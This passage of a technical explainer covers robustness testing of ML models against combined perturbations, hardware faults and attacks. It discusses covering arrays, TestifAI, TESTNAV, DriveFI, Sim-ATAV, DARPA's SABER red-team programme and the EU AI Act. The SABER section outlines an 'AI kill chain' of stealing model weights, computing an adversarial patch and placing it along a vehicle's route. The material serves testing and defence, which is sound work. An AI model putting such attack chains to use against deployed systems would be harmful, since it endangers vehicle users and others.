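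Even rare faults can matter, because a single wrong bit can sometimes do serious damage. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) studied 19 image classifiers and estimated that 40–50% of a network's weights are vulnerable, meaning that changing one bit of the weight can cut accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. The chance that a random flip does this much damage may be far lower, since most bits in a vulnerable weight may be harmless. If each vulnerable weight had one dangerous bit out of 32, about 1.4% of random flips would be seriously harmful.

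The longer a fault lasts, the more it affects the user of that device. Suppose one chip in 1,000 has a permanent fault that lowers its accuracy by 30 points. Average accuracy across all devices falls by only 0.03 points, but the user of the faulty chip loses 30 points until someone replaces it. A brief bit flip that causes the same loss for a single image would barely change any user's average. A useful field study would therefore count faults per device and record how long each one lasts, along with the temperature, voltage and sensor quality at the time.

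## How can a test suite cover many combinations without running them all?

Four perturbations at six severity levels each, including level 0, give 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations. Running the model on 10,000 test images in every configuration takes 12.96 million inferences. Adding hardware faults and attacks multiplies this number. The times in the table assume 10,000 inferences per second, a speed chosen for illustration.

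| What the tester runs | Inferences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Four perturbations, six levels each | 12.96 million | 22 minutes |
| The same on faulty hardware, with five fault rates and 30 fault maps per rate | 1.94 billion | 54 hours |
| The same again, with a 50-step attack computed for every case | 97.2 billion | 112 days |

The last row is an underestimate, because each step of the attack also needs a gradient, which takes longer to compute than an inference. Counting every order of the perturbations raises the number of configurations from 1,296 to 18,321. A configuration with four active perturbations, for example, can run in 24 orders.

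Real tests can also be much slower than this example. Arif and colleagues, whose TestifAI framework supplied the independence test discussed earlier, needed about 47 hours to run just 216 configurations on one task.

### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a small set of configurations in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. A factor is anything the tester varies, such as fog density or fault rate. The number t is the array's *strength*, and an array of strength 2, or pairwise array, contains every pair of levels from any two factors. The example below comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with threats added here as the factors.

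| Test | Fog | Noise | Faults | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

In the columns for fog and noise, test 1 has both off, test 2 has only noise on, test 3 has only fog on, and tests 4 and 5 have both on. Any other two columns also contain all four combinations. Five tests therefore cover every pair of settings, while running every combination takes 16. Fewer tests are needed because each one covers six pairs at once.

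When each factor has six levels, any two factors have 36 combinations, so a pairwise array needs at least 36 tests. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact minimum for four such factors as 37. An array of 36 tests would have to contain each pair exactly once, which is equivalent to solving Euler's 36 officers puzzle, and that puzzle has no solution.

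Covering triples takes far more tests. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives a minimum of 216 tests for four factors with six levels each. The table combines the two papers' results.

| What the array covers | Four six-level factors | Five six-level factors |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 37 | 39 |
| Every triple | 216 | Between 222 and 240 |
| Every configuration | 1,296 | 7,776 |

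A fifth factor multiplies the number of configurations by six but adds only two tests to the pairwise array. If the fifth factor is the fault rate, an array that uses each level about equally often has faults in 32 or 33 of its 39 tests. If each of those tests is repeated with 30 fault maps and every run uses 10,000 images, the whole suite takes just under 10 million inferences, while running every combination would take almost 200 times as many.

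Covering arrays are more useful for finding failures than for diagnosing them. In the five-test example, every test except the clean one has three active threats, so if accuracy collapses in test 2, the cause could be noise, faults, the attack or some combination of them. The array also has no single-threat tests, so the tester can't calculate interactions between threats. Measuring all six pairwise interactions takes 11 tests: one clean, four with a single threat and six with two.

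### Do most failures involve only a few factors?

Pairwise testing became popular for ordinary software because most software failures have simple triggers. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger failures in several kinds of software. For example, if a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, two conditions must hold.

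Testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of 109 flaws that had led to medical device recalls, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where it revealed over 80% of the flaws in correctness and in finding a workable plan, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

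The medical figure may be too favourable, because only 109 of the 342 software-related recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and simple failures may be easier to document.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the *interaction rule*, but warns that testing pairs isn't enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. That doesn't reduce the number of tests for a suite with only four factors, because covering every combination of four means running all 1,296 configurations. It does for larger suites. With six factors at six levels each, there are 46,656 configurations, but Colbourn and colleagues put the minimum number of tests needed to cover every combination of four factors (strength 4) between 1,332 and 1,656.

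The rule may not hold for neural networks. A software bug typically needs a few specific conditions, while a classifier can lose its lead gradually, as in the earlier example of fog and faults. If the lead is 3.5 points and each of four threats takes off 1 point, the model is right under any three threats but wrong under all four. It would pass every test in the five-test array, because none of them has all four threats active. In a pairwise array with six levels per factor, roughly half of the 37 tests have all four active, but they are a small sample of the 625 such configurations.

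Kuhn and colleagues say that testing every small combination is equivalent to exhaustive testing only if each variable has a few discrete values and the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Blur and noise vary continuously, so the tester has to assume that a model which works at one blur level also works at slightly different ones. Faults that persist or accumulate over time can make the software's behaviour depend on complex sequences.

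### Coverage of images and neurons

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) also applies the idea to a model's data. The researchers trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and its region in the latent space of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, and its latent space is the set of possible values of those numbers.

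The researchers then split the rotated images into those whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in the upright data and those with at least one new pair. At a rotation of 30°, the network correctly classified 76% of the images with only familiar pairs and 51% of the others. At 45°, it correctly classified 49% and 18%. New pairs are therefore a useful sign that an image will be hard to classify. But the experiment doesn't show how many threats it takes to cause a failure, and the result depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the latent-space region, they found no correlation between coverage and error.

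*Latent-space combinatorial testing* uses the compressed numbers to create new images. Arif and colleagues describe one such method, CIT4DNN, which learns a latent representation of the inputs and applies combinatorial testing to its dimensions to produce rare or varied images. The number of tests can stay small even with many dimensions. Dividing each of ten latent numbers into three ranges gives 59,049 combinations, but a pairwise array needs only 14 tests, according to Kokkala and colleagues' table.

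The drawback is that a latent number may not correspond to a recognisable condition such as fog or blur, so a tester might find that the model fails on an unusual image without learning which operating condition to avoid. The method also varies only the input, so hardware faults need separate factors.

Another approach covers combinations of active neurons instead of combinations of threats. In *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a solver to find small image changes that produced new pairs of active and inactive neurons in two MNIST networks. After they had worked through all the hidden layers, about 10% of all the images generated had fooled the network. Random testing appeared to do much worse, but the researchers had first removed the starting images on which it had already succeeded. The solver also looked for the smallest change that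 would produce each pair, which may explain part of its success.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage and still lists how coverage relates to the goals of testing as an open problem. A high neuron-coverage score is therefore weak evidence that a suite has found the dangerous combinations of threats.

### Predicting the untested combinations

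TestifAI runs only the simpler configurations and predicts the results of the others. The table shows the number of configurations for each number of active perturbations when each perturbation has six levels.

| | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three perturbations | 1 | 15 | 75 | 125 | – |
| Four perturbations | 1 | 20 | 150 | 500 | 625 |

The method has three steps.

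1. Run every configuration with at most two active perturbations. For each input, record the severity levels and whether the model was right.
2. Train a *random forest* on these records. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, here 100, each of which sorts configurations by questions such as "is blur above level 2?". Its prediction is the average of the trees' estimates.
3. Use the forest to predict accuracy for configurations with three or more active perturbations.

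With three perturbations, the tester runs 91 configurations instead of 216, saving 58%, and with four, 171 instead of 1,296, saving 87%. TestifAI also processes inputs in batches of 100 and stops testing a configuration once the results settle. Stopping early raised the saving with three perturbations to as much as 83%, but brought no further saving on the text task. Arif and colleagues put the overall saving at 60–80%.

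They tried the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, objects in driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions. To measure its errors, they also ran every configuration the method would normally skip. They report an aggregate error below 7% for predictions with three and four perturbations. Aggregate error compares average predicted and measured accuracy over a group of configurations, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

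More than 90% of the individual predictions for three perturbations were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. But this figure includes the configurations used for training, whose accuracy the forest reproduces almost exactly. If all the larger errors were in the 125 untested configurations, up to 17% of the predictions for those configurations could be off by more than 0.1.

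The most severe region was the hardest to predict. It contains the 27 configurations in which all three perturbations are at level 3 or higher, and the forest was trained on none of them. The largest error among the five tasks was 0.109, or about 11 percentage points. This is the error of an average over 27 configurations, so some individual errors were probably larger.

A random forest can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one it was trained on, because each tree predicts by averaging results from its training data. Suppose the clean model gets every image right, each of three perturbations at its highest level reduces accuracy to 80%, and each pair reduces it to 64%. If the effects multiply, all three together reduce accuracy to 51.2%, but a forest trained only on single perturbations and pairs can't predict less than 64%.

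This should make the forest predict too high an accuracy whenever a third perturbation does substantial further damage. The published errors can't confirm this, because the paper's explanation of positive and negative errors conflicts with its formula. Arif and colleagues also don't report how well simple multiplication would have predicted the same results. It would be a useful comparison because multiplication can predict accuracies below the lowest one measured.

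Arif and colleagues' choice of which configurations to run has better support. They compared training on the simplest configurations with training on the same number chosen at random, ten times for each training size. Training on the simplest ones consistently gave lower errors, with both three and four perturbations. Adding some results with three active perturbations improved the predictions further, and they recommend doing so if the tester suspects complex interactions.

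A tester who skips the configurations with three active perturbations might get somewhat larger errors than the published ones, because Arif and colleagues used measured results from those configurations to choose the forest's settings.

### Searching for severe but recognisable failures

A tester looking for the worst failures doesn't need an accurate prediction for every configuration. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches for configurations that greatly reduce a model's performance while keeping the input close to the original. Such failures are more informative than errors on an image that nobody could recognise.

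These two goals conflict, so usually no single configuration is best. Suppose blur at level 2 lowers accuracy by 10 points with an image similarity of 0.9, while noise at level 3 lowers it by 8 points with a similarity of 0.8. The blur does more damage and changes the image less, so the tester can discard the noise configuration. The configurations that remain after all such comparisons form the *Pareto front*.

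TESTNAV searches for the front with the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II. It starts with 110 random configurations and measures the performance loss and similarity for each. It then creates new configurations by mixing and slightly changing the severity levels of existing ones. It keeps the old and new configurations nearest the front, preferring ones that differ from the others, and repeats the process until the test budget runs out.

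The experiments covered image classification, detecting questions with the same meaning, and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task had four perturbations at six levels, which gave 1,296 configurations. The researchers ran them all to establish the true front, which contained 12 to 30 configurations depending on the task and similarity measure.

TESTNAV was compared with three other searches. Random search runs the configurations in random order. Greedy search repeatedly moves to the best neighbouring configuration and restarts when it can't improve. The genetic algorithm mixes and changes configurations as TESTNAV does but, like greedy search, ranks them by a single score, the lower of the performance loss and the similarity.

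The table shows *recall*, the share of the true front found so far, averaged over the whole search. A higher value means the search found the front earlier. Random search scores about 0.5 because it finds the front at a steady rate.

| Task and similarity measure | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SSIM | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Images, KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
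| Questions, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| Questions, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP, chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV beat random search in all eight settings but was the best method in only three. Its clearest advantage was on images. Arif and colleagues suggest that it does best when the front is broad, but greedy search won on the largest front, which had 30 configurations and came from MBPP with BERT-F1. The comparison also slightly favours TESTNAV, because the researchers tuned its parameters on the same four tasks and used the same values for the genetic algorithm.

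A simpler search, for high similarity alone, did nearly as well as TESTNAV, with average recall between 0.612 and 0.771. The top of this range is higher than any of TESTNAV's scores, so the simpler search must have outperformed it in at least one setting. Searching only for large performance losses scored between 0.185 and 0.384, worse than random order, because it concentrates on heavily damaged inputs. A tester with a small budget could therefore start with the mildest configurations and get much of the benefit.

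TESTNAV had to run between 35.8% and 89.3% of the space, or about 464 to 1,157 configurations, to find the complete front. In practice, a tester wouldn't know the front was complete without running the rest. TESTNAV is therefore more useful for finding some serious failures early than for establishing that none remain.

The true fronts also provide evidence about the interaction rule. For images with KID as the similarity measure, 16 of the 27 configurations on the front had three or four active perturbations. With SSIM, only 6 of 27 did. A suite limited to two active perturbations would miss all of these configurations. Some of the failures may not have needed three or more perturbations, though, because one severe perturbation may have caused most of the damage.

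### How many random faults are enough?

Nobody can test every fault map, so testers estimate the average effect from a random sample. Suppose each trial injects a new random fault, runs one randomly chosen input and records whether the output is wrong. The number of trials needed is

n = z² · p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error and z depends on the confidence level. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If the tester has no idea of the error rate, the safe choice is p = 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of one percentage point,

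n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 9,604

A margin of error of five percentage points needs only 385 trials, while a margin of 0.1 points needs 960,400. The size of the network hardly affects the number of trials. The CIFAR-10 network of Stutz and colleagues has about 44 million bits in its weights, and correcting for sampling from a finite set of single-bit flips lowers the requirement for a one-point margin only from 9,604 trials to 9,602.

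A margin of one percentage point is too coarse for rare failures. If one flip in 100,000 is catastrophic, a test of 9,604 random flips has a 91% chance of missing all of them. Even if none of the 9,604 trials fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

The formula assumes independent trials, but images that share a fault map aren't independent. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 31 points between maps, as it did between Dangarikar and Merkel's runs at 40% faults, a test with 30 maps and 10,000 images per map would take 300,000 inferences and still have a margin of error of almost 12 points. Drawing a new map for every image would give a margin of one point with 9,604 inferences.

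However, a test that uses each map only once can't distinguish a fleet in which every chip is right 70% of the time from one in which 70% of chips are always right and the rest always fail. A compromise is to use many maps with a moderate number of images each, such as 1,000 maps with 100 images. This takes 100,000 inferences, a third as many as the test with 30 maps, and gives a better estimate of both the average and the spread.

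Estimating an interaction takes more trials than estimating a single accuracy with the same precision. If the tester estimates the four accuracies of a two-by-two test from separate samples of 9,604 trials, the margin of error can be two points for the interaction, compared with one for a single accuracy. The paired comparison described earlier usually narrows the interaction's margin.

### Adding attacks and faults to the suite

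So far, TESTNAV and TestifAI have combined only input perturbations, not hardware faults. Arif and colleagues exclude gradient-based attacks from TestifAI because these attacks have no meaningful discrete severity levels.

This objection is only partly convincing, because a tester can divide an attack's budget into levels, as MultiRobustBench did with its 20 strengths. A larger difficulty is that a budget, unlike a blur level, doesn't specify a fixed change to the image. An adaptive attack has to search again for every combination of blur, noise and faults, and the search may work better for some combinations than for others. A forest trained on the results would learn the search's weaknesses as well as the model's.

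If the tester describes hardware faults only by their rate, the forest can predict average accuracy but not how much accuracy varies between fault maps. Adding the location of each fault would create far too many factors. A summary such as the number of faulty high-order bits might work better, but it would need testing.

Faults would distort TESTNAV's search. A faulty weight changes the model but not the image, so any configuration with only faults has perfect similarity. If the highest fault rate reduces accuracy by 60 points on clean images, TESTNAV would discard every configuration with a smaller loss, including all the moderate combinations of fog, noise and faults. An attack with a small pixel budget would have a similar effect. For mixed threats, the likelihood of the combination occurring in use might be a better second objective than similarity, but estimating it requires data on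 how often the threats occur together.

Covering arrays adapt more easily, because they need only a list of levels for each factor. A suite might have four image corruptions, a fault rate and an attack budget, each at six levels, which gives 46,656 possible configurations. According to Kokkala and colleagues' table, 41 tests are enough to cover every pair of levels from different factors. Even if every test used 30 fault maps, 10,000 images and a 50-step attack, the suite would take 615 million inferences, or about 17 hours at the speed assumed earlier, plus the time for gradients.

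The tester could add the clean test and the 30 single-threat tests to predict accuracy in each of the 41 combinations. If accuracy in a combination falls far below its prediction, the tester can rerun it with one threat switched off at a time, which takes six more tests when six threats are active. If accuracy recovers only when the faults or the fog are switched off, those two are the natural pair for a full two-by-two test.

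## How are complete systems tested, and what do standards and laws require?

The harm from a model's error depends on how the rest of the system handles it. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of camera frames during a 30-second drive. If the misses are scattered, a tracker can fill the gaps using earlier frames. If they are consecutive, the detection rate is still 90%, but the car goes three seconds without detecting the pedestrian and travels 60 metres in that time at 20 metres per second.

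Testers judge vehicles by collisions and lane departures, robots by completed tasks, and military drones by completed missions. These outcomes are all-or-nothing, and some are rare, so testers often also record a continuous measure, such as the smallest distance to another object.

### Steps of a simulated test

Most tests of whole vehicles start in simulation. A test that combines all three kinds of threat could run like this:

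1. Choose the scenario, including the road, the other vehicles, the pedestrians and their speeds.
2. Set the weather and the light.
3. Compute what each sensor would record, with its normal noise.
4. Inject a hardware fault at a chosen moment and keep it in place for as long as a real one would last.
5. Apply the attack, either to an object in the scene or to the recorded data.
6. Let the system steer and brake, move the simulated vehicle, and repeat from step 3 until the run ends.
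7. Record collisions, distances and any loss of control.

Step 6 makes the test a *closed loop*, in which each decision changes what the sensors record next. This complicates the search for interactions. If fog makes a car slow down, the car spends longer in front of an adversarial sign, so the fog affects the attack by changing the car's speed as well as the camera image. For a two-by-two test, the tester can start all four runs from the same scenario and compare their overall outcomes, because the individual frames soon stop matching.

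### Sim-ATAV and the search for dangerous scenes

Sim-ATAV, a framework from Toyota and Arizona State University, searches for scenes that put a simulated car in danger. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) simulated a car with one camera on a street with parked cars and a jaywalking pedestrian. They varied thirteen discrete factors, such as car models, clothing colours and whether there was fog, and three continuous ones, which were two starting positions and the pedestrian's speed. With each continuous factor divided into four steps, there were 31.25 billion combinations.

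A covering array of 47 tests contained all 2,562 pairs of levels. The researchers then took the most promising tests, kept their discrete choices fixed and searched over the continuous values with simulated annealing. This method makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. They looked for borderline cases, in which the car barely hit or barely missed something, because severe collisions were easy to find with such a simple controller and many might have been unavoidable. Over 20 trials of 200 simulations each, their approach came closer to the borderline on average than random search, with or without a covering array.

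Testers need the closed loop because a missed detection does not always cause a crash. In a covering-array test, the detector failed to recognise a white car ahead, but the simulated car steered around it. When the search changed only the continuous values, detection failures for the same white car led to a rear-end collision.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019), the extended version, added radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It also checked separate requirements for the sensors and for the whole car. In a new pedestrian scenario that used only the camera, the researchers ran 195 covering-array tests and then up to 300 more simulations per requirement.

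| Requirement | Failures in 195 tests | Further failures found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the whole car | 67 | 5 |
| Performance of the sensors | 65 | 8 |
| No sensor fault leads to a system failure | 67 | 12 |

The first row probably includes some failures that no detector could have prevented. The car started at speeds of up to 30 metres per second and was 1.4 seconds from impact when the pedestrian stood directly in front of it. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 42 metres in that time but needs about 56 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 8 metres per second squared. The third requirement helps separate such cases from failures caused by the perception system.

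In another scenario, a second car ran a red light while all three sensors were active. The search found a failure after 58 simulations. The system misjudged the other car's position, predicted no collision and kept going. When merging sensor data, it took an object's type from the camera where possible and its position from lidar or radar. A system with rules like these may cope with losing one sensor but lack an essential piece of information after losing two, so tests of one sensor at a time can miss the danger.

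Both versions of Sim-ATAV vary the environment, but neither injects hardware faults or computes attacks on pixels. Tuncali and colleagues warn that attacks on a single component may not have the same effect on a closed-loop system, which is designed to tolerate some errors.

### DriveFI and the search for dangerous faults

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for combinations of a fault and a traffic situation. Their tool, DriveFI, injected faults into two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. The outcome measure was the *safety potential*:

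δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it travels before stopping under the strongest comfortable braking. The car is safe while δ is above zero, both ahead and to the side. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the nearest obstacle is 45 metres away. Its straight-line stopping distance is v²/2a, or 40 metres, so δ is 5 metres. If a fault raises the speed by 10%, the stopping distance becomes 48.4 metres and δ falls to −3.4 metres.

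Jha and colleagues listed 98,400 faults, each of which set the output of some software module to its minimum or maximum. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days, or nine minutes per fault. DriveFI instead used a *Bayesian network*, a statistical model of how the system's variables depend on one another:

1. Set one variable to its faulty value and cut the links that normally determine it.
2. Predict the car's most likely speed, acceleration and other motion at the next time step.
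3. Calculate δ from that motion.
4. Keep the fault if δ is above zero without it and at or below zero with it.

This picked out 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them proved to be real hazards. The four hours presumably cover only the selection, because simulating all 561 faults at nine minutes each would take three and a half days. All 460 hazards occurred in 68 of 7,200 scenes, each a single camera frame.

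In one example, the car was travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle cut in and reduced the safety margin δ from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. The car was still safe after the cut-in, and the throttle error might have been harmless if the margin had still been 20 metres.

By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. Of the single-bit errors, 1.93% silently changed a driving command, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% of injections crashed or froze the software. Jha and colleagues give several reasons for this resilience. The systems recompute their decisions 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error seldom lasts long enough to matter. Filters combine the sensor data with earlier estimates, a controller smooths sudden commands, and many scenes have nothing nearby to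 hit.

The comparison with random testing overstates DriveFI's advantage, though. If the random injections had come from the same list of 98,400 faults, about 23 of the 5,000 would have been among the 460 known hazards. They found none, which implies that most of the random faults were milder, such as single flipped bits that never reached a module's output. The study also doesn't show how many hazards the network missed, because nobody simulated the rest of the list.

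DriveFI covers hardware faults and traffic, but not attacks or bad weather. Its model of the car's motion leaves out skidding, so the model would need changes to predict the effect of a fault on a wet road. ALLUDE, the 2026 system that painted simulated cars, covers attacks and weather, but its experiments scored the detector, not the driving.

### Testing the real computer

A *hardware-in-the-loop* test connects the vehicle's actual computer to a simulated world. The simulator sends the computer sensor data in real time, and the computer returns steering and braking commands. This reveals problems that a software simulation usually leaves out, such as late results, full memory or a processor that slows down when it gets hot.

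Testing with the real computers connected can also check assumptions about recovery. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle the crashes and freezes in their experiment. A tester can freeze the main computer and time the handover to its backup. At 33.5 metres per second, a vehicle travels almost 17 metres without control during a half-second delay.

The drawback is that these tests run in real time, so a nine-minute drive takes nine minutes to test, and each parallel test needs another computer. Data sent directly to the computer also bypasses the lens and the image sensor. Putting a screen in front of the camera includes them in the test, but the screen can't reproduce the brightness of direct sunlight.

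Radiation-beam tests, described earlier, add realistic faults. The tester doesn't have to guess which circuits fail, because the neutrons strike all of them. Dividing the number of wrong outputs by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the chip's sensitivity, and multiplying this by the natural neutron rate gives a failure rate for normal use:

failures per hour = (wrong outputs / neutrons per cm²) × natural neutrons per cm² per hour

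Suppose a chip produces 50 wrong outputs after 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre. The usual reference rate at sea level is 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, so the estimate is 6.5 failures per billion hours. That many neutrons would take about 880,000 years to arrive naturally, but a beam that delivers a million per square centimetre per second supplies them in about 28 hours.

A beam test could also cover the other threats if the tester alternated clear, foggy and attacked images while the beam was on, and counted how often the chip's output differed from its fault-free output for the same image. Faults strike at the same average rate whatever the image, so more changed outputs on foggy images would mean that faults are more likely to change the output when the image is foggy. Confirming such a difference takes a lot of beam time. With equal exposure, 50 changed outputs on clear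 images and 70 on foggy ones would differ by only 1.8 standard errors.

### What SABER sets out to test

The US military's research agency, DARPA, is testing combined attacks on real vehicles in its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers had not fully explored "how an adversary can combine these things to cause real harm on the battlefield".

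The SABER programme is building a *red team*, a group that plays the adversary, which will use four types of technique. Physical techniques alter the scene, for example with a printed patch. Adversarial-AI techniques compute inputs that mislead a model. Cyber techniques break into computers and networks, and electronic warfare disrupts sensors with radio waves, light or other emissions. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, states the programme's hypothesis that a red team with state-of-the-art techniques of these types can assess military AI systems more effectively than one without them.

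DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), limits the programme to attacks that work through the AI. The red team may change a model's weights to make a vehicle steer wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. It may also steal the weights to prepare a better attack. The systems under test use models that interpret sensor data, not generative AI.

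The techniques can form a sequence that DARPA calls an *AI kill chain*. For example, the red team might copy a model's weights over a network, use them to compute a patch, print the patch and place it beside the route. This chain uses three types of technique, but only the patch is active when the model makes its error, so the interaction order, as defined here, is one. If the team also dazzled a second sensor as the vehicle passed, two threats would act together.

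Deliberate threats in SABER can enter through the environment, the input or the stored model. The tests take place outdoors, so natural conditions such as glare and weather also vary. The plan does not include accidental hardware faults.

DARPA argues that laboratory studies, with full access to the model and its input, give an upper bound on what attacks can do in the field. That is reasonable for a single attack under otherwise identical conditions, but it doesn't hold for combinations, as the earlier painted-car example showed. The detector missed the car in light fog but found it at clear noon.

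### The two exercises

SABER plans one exercise with an autonomous ground vehicle and one with small drones. The red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed on its way to a goal in the ground exercise, and to make reconnaissance or strike missions fail in the drone exercise. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing tools, to set a baseline.

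A government "red" team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks with tools from the contractors, while separate "blue" teams supply the vehicles. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment lasts at least seven days, and the red team's knowledge of the target ranges from full access to almost none. The red team also has to consider several sensors. DARPA expected the ground vehicle to carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar and radar, while the drone would probably carry only the two kinds of camera.

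Average speed is easy to measure but can hide dangerous failures. If a patch makes a rock invisible to the vehicle, the vehicle may not slow down until it hits the rock. Speed is more informative when reported with collisions and human interventions.

DARPA combines damage, time and cost into one score for the red team's effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect each part's importance. The targets are increases of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

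If the weights are equal and the baseline is P = 0.6, T = 0.5 and C = 0.4, the score is 2.0 and the final target is 2.8. The red team could reach that target by slowing the vehicle to 17% of its normal speed instead of 60%, or by cutting T to 0.25 and C to 0.22 with no extra damage. Rewarding cheap and fast attacks makes sense for judging a red team, since they are more of a threat. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that combined attacks do more damage, so DARPA would need to publish P separately to show whether they do.

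The hypothesis also compares teams rather than threats, so a red team with better tools might win by using one excellent patch. To learn whether a patch and a dazzled sensor interact, the team would need a two-by-two test over the same route. A week may not allow many repetitions. With ten runs in each condition and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second between runs, the 95% margin of error for the interaction in average speed is about 2.5 metres per second.

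### Contracts and status

At least three companies have SABER contracts. BAE Systems' contract is worth $3.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026) and was awarded on 1 February 2026 (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's is worth up to $4.7 million and runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which lists 51 bids. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, together with Scientific Systems Company.

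The call for proposals sets aside four months for preparation, nine for each exercise and two for wrapping up. With a February 2026 start, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the four ground experiments would be finished by December 2026, though DARPA may have changed the dates.

No results appear to be public yet, and detailed ones may never be, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and DARPA reviews every publication in advance. The programme isn't meant to produce defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the teams that supply the vehicles.

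The ground vehicles may come from RACER, a DARPA programme for fast off-road driving. In a question to DARPA, a bidder named RACER as the target, and DARPA answered without correcting this. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a RACER trial at Fort Knox in mid-October, in which four vehicles found and tracked simulated enemies while a human approved any use of weapons. The article does not mention any attacks on the vehicles' AI.

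SABER's approach addresses a gap in testing, whatever its results. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that testing had focused too much on the model, when an adversary can also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the process that trains and installs the model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It gives redundancy, such as backup systems, as one solution. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against people who try to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

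Paragraph 4 therefore covers both hardware faults and environmental conditions, but neither paragraph requires a test of faults and attacks together. The closest requirement is a provision in Article 9, on risk management, which requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact when they choose safety measures. A provider could take that as a reason to check whether a defence against attacks weakens fault tolerance, as adversarial training did in some of the MNIST experiments, but the provision does not prescribe any particular test.

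Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets the latest starting dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

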